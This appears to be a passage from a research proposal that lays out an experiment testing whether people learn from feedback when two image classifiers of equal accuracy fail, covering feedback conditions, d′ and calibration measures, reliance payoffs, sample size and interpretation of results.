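Inventing the answers of systems X and Y would be easiest, but people may not behave with a simulated AI as they would with a real one. Raees and Papangelis (2026) give this warning in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice, seven of which used a simulated AI. A sceptic could also object that no real system fails in such a convenient pattern.

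Researchers could instead train two real classifiers, each with a different gap in its training. *PUG* trained a classifier on animals against 50 of the 64 backgrounds. The classifier got more than 99% of the training pictures right but only 80% of those with the other 14 backgrounds. A classifier trained on only 30 backgrounds did much worse on the rest. To build system X, researchers could train a classifier on fully visible birds in ordinary poses, with every kind of light and background. System Y would learn from partly hidden and oddly posed birds, but only in good light and uncluttered scenes.

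They would then have to measure the errors, because gaps in training don't always have the expected effect. In *PUG*, showing the classifier some of the animals against every background made it worse at recognising the others against backgrounds they had not been paired with in training.

Searching for a suitable pair among existing systems looks less promising. *PUG* also tested 11 classifiers on pictures that varied one thing at a time. When the object turned around its vertical axis, a version of CLIP got 52% right and the classifier ResNet-101 got 45%. When the light varied, CLIP got 4% and ResNet-101 got 14%. These differences go in opposite directions, as the experiment requires, but both classifiers did so badly in difficult light that nobody would learn from either one that light doesn't matter.

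Even specially trained systems are unlikely to have exactly equal accuracy. Researchers can correct this by making far more pictures than they need and choosing among them. They might aim for each system to fail on 10% of pictures with neither of its two problem conditions, 40% of those with one and 70% of those with both. Because each condition is present in half of the pictures, the overall error rate would be

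¼ × 10% + ½ × 40% + ¼ × 70% = 40%

The researchers would choose which pictures to show, but the systems' answers would be real. Their choice of pictures could create an accidental pattern, for instance if system X's errors were mostly on brown birds. To check for this, they could test whether a program that already accounts for the four conditions predicts the errors better when it is also given the birds' colour, species or size.

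A bird app that was wrong 40% of the time would have few users. The experiment needs an error rate this high because people have only about an hour to learn from the errors. The effect of each condition is less exaggerated than the overall error rate. On average, hiding the bird raises system X's error rate by 30 percentage points, from 25% to 55%, compared with 25 points in the earlier example of the app that fails on hidden birds.

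Players of the factory game hardly improved when errors were this unpredictable, so the participants might learn nothing. Results are more encouraging for a task in which people predict sun or rain from combinations of cards. In one version, described in *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems*, the four cards were followed by sun 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the time, respectively. Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex (2022), in *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?*, found that most young adults gave different weights to different cards. People can therefore learn several unreliable signs at once, at least when they have no prior beliefs about them.

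The closest existing design is in *Do autistic individuals show atypical performance in probabilistic learning?*, where participants predicted whether an art critic would like a picture. The 16 pictures combined four features with two values each, such as an orange or purple background, and each picture had its own probability of a high rating. The researchers randomised which features mattered most for each participant. Participants start with no opinion about what an orange background predicts, but most people already have an opinion about taking photographs in the dark.

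### What each group sees

All participants would first predict the result for 32 pictures without feedback, so that researchers know what they believed at the start. They would then practise in one of four ways on 160 pictures, which show each of ten birds in all 16 versions.

| Group | What participants see during practice | What they could learn |
|---|---|---|
| True feedback | Whether system X or Y was right on each picture | How often and when the system fails |
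| Shuffled feedback | The same number of "right" and "wrong" marks, in random order | Only how often it fails |
| No feedback | The pictures alone | Nothing about the system |
| Written rule | The pictures, and a statement of when system X or Y fails | When it fails, without having to discover it |

For the shuffled group, a computer would assign the 64 "wrong" marks and 96 "right" marks to the pictures at random. People in this group get as much practice as those with true feedback and can learn the same error rate, so any advantage of true feedback must come from knowing which pictures failed. Each participant should get a different random assignment, because a chance pattern in a shared one, such as too many "wrong" marks on dark pictures, could mislead the whole group in the same way. Researchers would have to explain the deception to participants afterwards.

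Participants would see only "right" or "wrong" as feedback. Showing them the system's answer too might help them learn more, as it helped the programs that Han and Zhang trained to predict errors, but people in the shuffled group would then notice that their feedback was false whenever a correct answer was marked "wrong". An additional group could see the answers as well, to measure how much they help.

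The people given a written rule show how well the others could do if they discovered the pattern. If the people with the rule also do badly, the difficulty is in recognising the conditions or applying the rule.

The experiment needs six groups. True feedback and written rules each require two, one for each system. The other two groups don't depend on a system, so researchers can compare the same predictions with both systems' errors.

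### New birds, a week's delay and a different system

After practice, participants would predict whether the system would fail on each of 80 pictures, without feedback and without seeing the system's answers. The pictures would show ten birds that had not appeared earlier in the experiment, so participants couldn't rely on remembering, for example, that the system failed on a wren behind a branch.

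Half of the new birds should be familiar, such as robins and mallards, and half should be species that hardly any participant can name. With an obscure species, a participant has to judge the picture, as the birdwatcher does. At the end of the session, each participant would try to name every bird from a clear picture, and researchers would separately analyse the ones that participant couldn't name.

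A week later, participants would return for another 80 pictures of new birds. Some won't come back, and those who learned nothing may be the least likely to. Researchers should therefore compare each person's second score with their first, not with the first session's average.

The people who had true feedback would then get 80 more pictures with feedback. Half of them would still get feedback on the system they know, while the other half would be switched to the other system without being told. Because both systems are wrong 40% of the time, people couldn't detect the change from the overall error rate. Researchers could measure how many pictures it takes before people drop the old rule, and whether those who learned it well take longer than those who learned little.

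### Hits, false alarms and d′

Psychologists have a standard way to separate someone's ability to detect something from her general readiness to report it. A hit here is a failure that the participant predicted, and a false alarm is a right answer that she expected to be wrong. If *H* is the share of errors she predicts and *F* the share of right answers she doubts, then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

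*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area below it. The first number, *d′* (pronounced "d-prime"), measures discrimination and is zero if she predicts failure equally often for errors and right answers. The second, *c*, is positive if she is reluctant to predict failure and negative if she does so readily.

In the example of the app that fails on hidden birds, predicting failure for every hidden bird gives 60% hits and 15.6% false alarms. So

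*d′* = *z*(0.60) − *z*(0.156) ≈ 0.25 + 1.01 ≈ 1.27

Someone who always expects the app to be right makes more correct predictions but has a *d′* of zero. Because *z*(0) is infinite, researchers replace rates of 0 and 1 with values just inside that range. *Visual perceptual learning is effective in the illusory far*, for example, used 0.01 and 0.99. The newcomers in the 2017 study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues had a *d′* of only about 0.3.

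Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, recommend this approach for studies of lie detection because the percentage of correct judgements can confuse a tendency to call people liars with an ability to spot lies. However, *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalysed 14 experiments with 32,776 judgements and found that percent correct and sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated, probably because such experiments usually contain about as many lies as truths. But the two measures can disagree badly for a good bird app, because it is right far more often than it is wrong.

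But a high *d′* doesn't show that anyone has learned anything. The next table shows how people who follow fixed rules score on the test pictures.

| Predicts failure when | Hits, system X | False alarms, system X | Correct predictions, system X | *d′*, system X | *d′*, system Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Two or more of the four conditions are present | 83% | 59% | 58% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
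| The bird is hidden or oddly posed | 94% | 63% | 60% | 1.22 | 0 |
| The bird is hidden and oddly posed | 44% | 13% | 70% | 0.99 | 0 |

A newcomer who distrusts any picture with several problems would score 0.71 on both systems before seeing either make an error. In an experiment with one system, that score is high enough that it could be mistaken for learning. Someone who has learned system X's weaknesses scores higher on X but zero on Y, a difference that can't come from a general distrust of bad pictures.

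### Calibration and the weight of each condition

With each prediction, participants would also estimate the chance that the system is wrong. These estimates are well calibrated if, for example, the system fails on about 70% of the pictures to which a participant gives a 70% chance of error. A participant can be well calibrated without knowing which pictures will cause errors. If the system fails on 40% of the pictures, a person with shuffled feedback who answers "40%" every time is perfectly calibrated. Another participant may know exactly which pictures are riskier but put the chance of error at 95% when it is 70%. She would override too many answers when a wrong answer does little harm.

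To find out which conditions a participant has learned, researchers can calculate the weight she gives to each one. Since the pictures are balanced, this takes only a subtraction:

*w*_occlusion = (share of hidden birds for which she predicts failure) − (share of other birds for which she does)

If she predicts failure for 28 of 40 hidden birds and 12 of 40 fully visible ones, the weight is 70% − 30%, or 40 points. The other three weights work in the same way. They combine into a single number that shows which system her predictions fit:

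*K* = (*w*_occlusion + *w*_pose) − (*w*_clutter + *w*_light)

The formula gives 60 for system X and −60 for system Y when applied to the systems' actual errors instead of her predictions. A participant who worries equally about all four conditions has a *K* of zero. Many people may start with a *K* of, say, −20 because they worry most about darkness, but this would affect both groups, so it cancels out when researchers subtract the average *K* of the group that practised with Y from the average of the group that practised with X. This difference is the main result of the experiment.

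Averages can hide how individuals learn. *Strategy Development and Feedback Processing During Complex Category Learning* describes earlier work on the weather task in which some people combined several cards, some relied on a single card, and others learned only from rounds that showed one card and guessed in the rest. If half of the people who practised with system X learned only about leaves and the other half only about poses, their average weights would make it look as if everyone had learned a bit about both. Researchers should therefore also look at each person's weights.

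### Do people act on what they know?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues left it to future work to test whether people who predict an AI's behavior more accurately also get better results with it. This requires a separate test that uses new pictures and doesn't ask people for predictions, because being asked might make them more careful.

Most studies of reliance first ask the participant for her own answer, then show her the AI's and let her change her mind. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes in such studies, based on whether she or the AI was right and whether she switched to the AI's answer or kept her own. If she and the AI agree, nobody can tell whether she relied on it. This procedure doesn't suit the birdwatcher, who has no initial answer of her own.

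The test also measures the wrong ability if participants can recognise what is in the picture, because they can then judge the label without knowing when the classifier fails. Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, showed 74 people 160 pictures with labels from a real classifier. Half of the pictures were clear, and half were cropped and blurred. On clear pictures, participants accepted 87% of the right labels and 7% of the wrong ones. On unclear pictures, they accepted 60% of the right labels and 31% of the wrong ones. They were mostly checking the labels themselves and did worse when they couldn't see well. They could not have learned to distrust the classifier more on unclear pictures, because Ingram and colleagues had chosen the pictures so that the classifier was wrong on half of each kind.

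The reliance test should therefore use only birds that participants can't name. For each of 80 pictures, the participant would see the system's answer and either accept or reject it. She would earn 10 cents for accepting a correct answer, lose 10 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earn nothing for rejecting. With these payoffs, she should accept whenever the chance of error is below 50%. For system X, she should reject only the 20 answers about birds that are both hidden and oddly posed.

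To interpret the earnings, researchers could adapt a method from *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which separates reliance loss from discrimination loss. Reliance loss is the money participants lose by accepting too many or too few answers, and discrimination loss is the money they lose by accepting the wrong ones. To tell the two apart, researchers compare each participant with an ideal one who accepts the same number of answers but always picks those most likely to be right.

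| What the participant accepts from system X | Answers accepted | Average earnings | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All except birds both hidden and oddly posed | 60 | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 80 | 160 | 80 | 0 |
| Only birds neither hidden nor oddly posed | 20 | 160 | 80 | 0 |
| 60 answers picked at random | 60 | 120 | 0 | 120 |

The amounts are in cents. The second and third participants earn the same, but only the third has learned when the system fails. She is too cautious, and telling her the error rates might correct this. The last participant accepts exactly the right number of answers and would look sensible to a researcher who counted only acceptances.

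Asking people how much they trust the system can't replace this test. Raees and Papangelis point out that a person can trust a system highly without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### How many people and how many pictures?

Researchers want to draw conclusions about people and pictures in general, but an experiment includes only some of each. With five test pictures for each of the 16 combinations, a single odd picture can distort the result. For example, one of the dark pictures might show a white egret that everybody can still see clearly. Recruiting another thousand people wouldn't help, because they would all see the same pictures. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* makes this point about reasoning experiments, in which researchers want to learn about logical arguments in general, not only the ones they used.

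A mixed model allows for both kinds of variation. Let *e* be 1 if the system gets the picture wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and let *T* be 1 for a participant with true feedback and 0 for one with shuffled feedback. If *P* is the chance that she predicts failure, the core of the model is

*z*(*P*) = *a* + *d·e* + *g·T* + *h·T·e*

For someone with shuffled feedback, *T* is zero, so her false-alarm rate is given by *z*(*F*) = *a* and her hit rate by *z*(*H*) = *a* + *d*. Her *d′* is the difference, *d*. With true feedback, *d′* becomes *d* + *h*, so a positive *h* means that discrimination has improved. The term *g* shows whether true feedback has also changed how often people doubt right answers. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* used a model of this kind to compare how well two groups of students knew which words they had misspelled. A mixed model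 adds terms that let each person and each picture differ from the average, and let feedback affect some pictures more than others.

For a first idea of the number of people needed, researchers can leave the pictures' variation aside and use a formula:

*n* = 2(*σ*_people² + *σ*_chance²)(1.96 + 1.28)² / *δ*²

Here *δ* is the smallest difference in average *K* between the X and Y groups that the researchers want to detect. The two numbers in brackets give a 90% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose *δ* is 20 points, a sixth of the 120-point difference between the systems, and people's true *K* values have a standard deviation of 40. With 80 predictions per person, chance adds variation with a standard deviation of about 22. The formula then gives *n* ≈ 110 people in each group, or about 660 across all six.

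Each group would still need 97 people with 160 test pictures per person, and about 135 with only 40. Extra people therefore help more than extra predictions from the same people. *How Many Participants?* found the same in simulated reaction-time experiments, where spreading a fixed number of trials over many participants was usually best.

The formula's result is probably too low because it ignores differences between pictures. Brysbaert and Stevens (*Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, 2018) note that most such formulas don't cover experiments that sample both people and materials. They recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people and 40 items, but this recommendation is for reaction times, which carry more information than yes-or-no predictions.

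Simulation is a more reliable way to choose the number of people and pictures. Researchers would first run a small pilot to see how much people and pictures vary. They would then simulate a complete experiment in which the true difference in *K* is 20 points, analyse it with the mixed model and record whether the analysis finds the difference. Repeating this a thousand times would let them estimate how often an experiment of that size would succeed. If it succeeds less than 90% of the time, they would add people or pictures and try again. They should also simulate experiments in which nobody learns anything, to check that the analysis seldom finds learning in them.

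### What the results would mean

Before collecting data, the researchers should publish what they will count as success or failure. Otherwise they could easily find some condition, group or kind of bird for which the results looked good.

| Result on new birds | What it would mean for the claim |
|---|---|
| People who practised with X and Y distrust different pictures, each group predicts its own system better than the shuffled group does, and it earns more | Strong support: people learn the conditions from experience and act on them |
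| The predictions differ as above, but earnings do not improve | People learn the conditions but do not use them |
| The predictions differ for familiar birds only | Little support, because the birdwatcher needs help with birds she can't name |
| The predictions differ at first but not after a week | Weak support: the knowledge fades without practice |
| X and Y groups make the same predictions, with a *d′* above zero | People rely on what they believed beforehand or on their own eyesight |
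| True and shuffled feedback change only how often people predict failure | People learn the base rate |
| People predict well for the practice birds but not for new ones | People remember pictures or species |
| Only people with a written rule distrust the right pictures | People can use the conditions but do not discover them in 160 pictures |
| Even people with a written rule do no better than the rest | The conditions are too hard to recognise or apply |

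The test would need to repeat a few pictures from practice so that results for those birds could be compared with results for new ones. Mixed results are also likely. People might learn about leaves but not about clutter, for instance, because leaves are easy to see, while people disagree about how crowded a scene has to be to count as cluttered. This difference would appear in the separate weights for leaves and clutter.

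Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. Suppose the X and Y groups differ by 5 points in *K*, with a 95% confidence interval from −7 to 17. The whole interval is below the 20 points that the researchers chose as the smallest difference worth having, so they could conclude that 160 pictures with feedback teach people too little to matter. If the interval ran from −25 to 35, the experiment would have been too small to show whether the difference reaches 20 points.

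If participants did not learn the failure conditions, that result would be hard to dismiss, because the experiment makes learning easier than ordinary use does. Participants see 64 errors in one session, learn about each one immediately and practise on pictures in which the conditions are clearly present or absent. However, the session lasts only an hour, and someone who uses an app for years might eventually learn more, though more slowly.

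A positive result would show that people can learn these conditions when a system's errors follow them closely. Researchers would then have to repeat the test with an app that people already use. They could no longer choose how strongly each condition affects the errors, and they would probably have to show many more pictures to collect enough errors. They would also lose the comparison between X and Y unless they found a second app with different weaknesses. The easiest option might be to keep the app's old version when the company releases an update.
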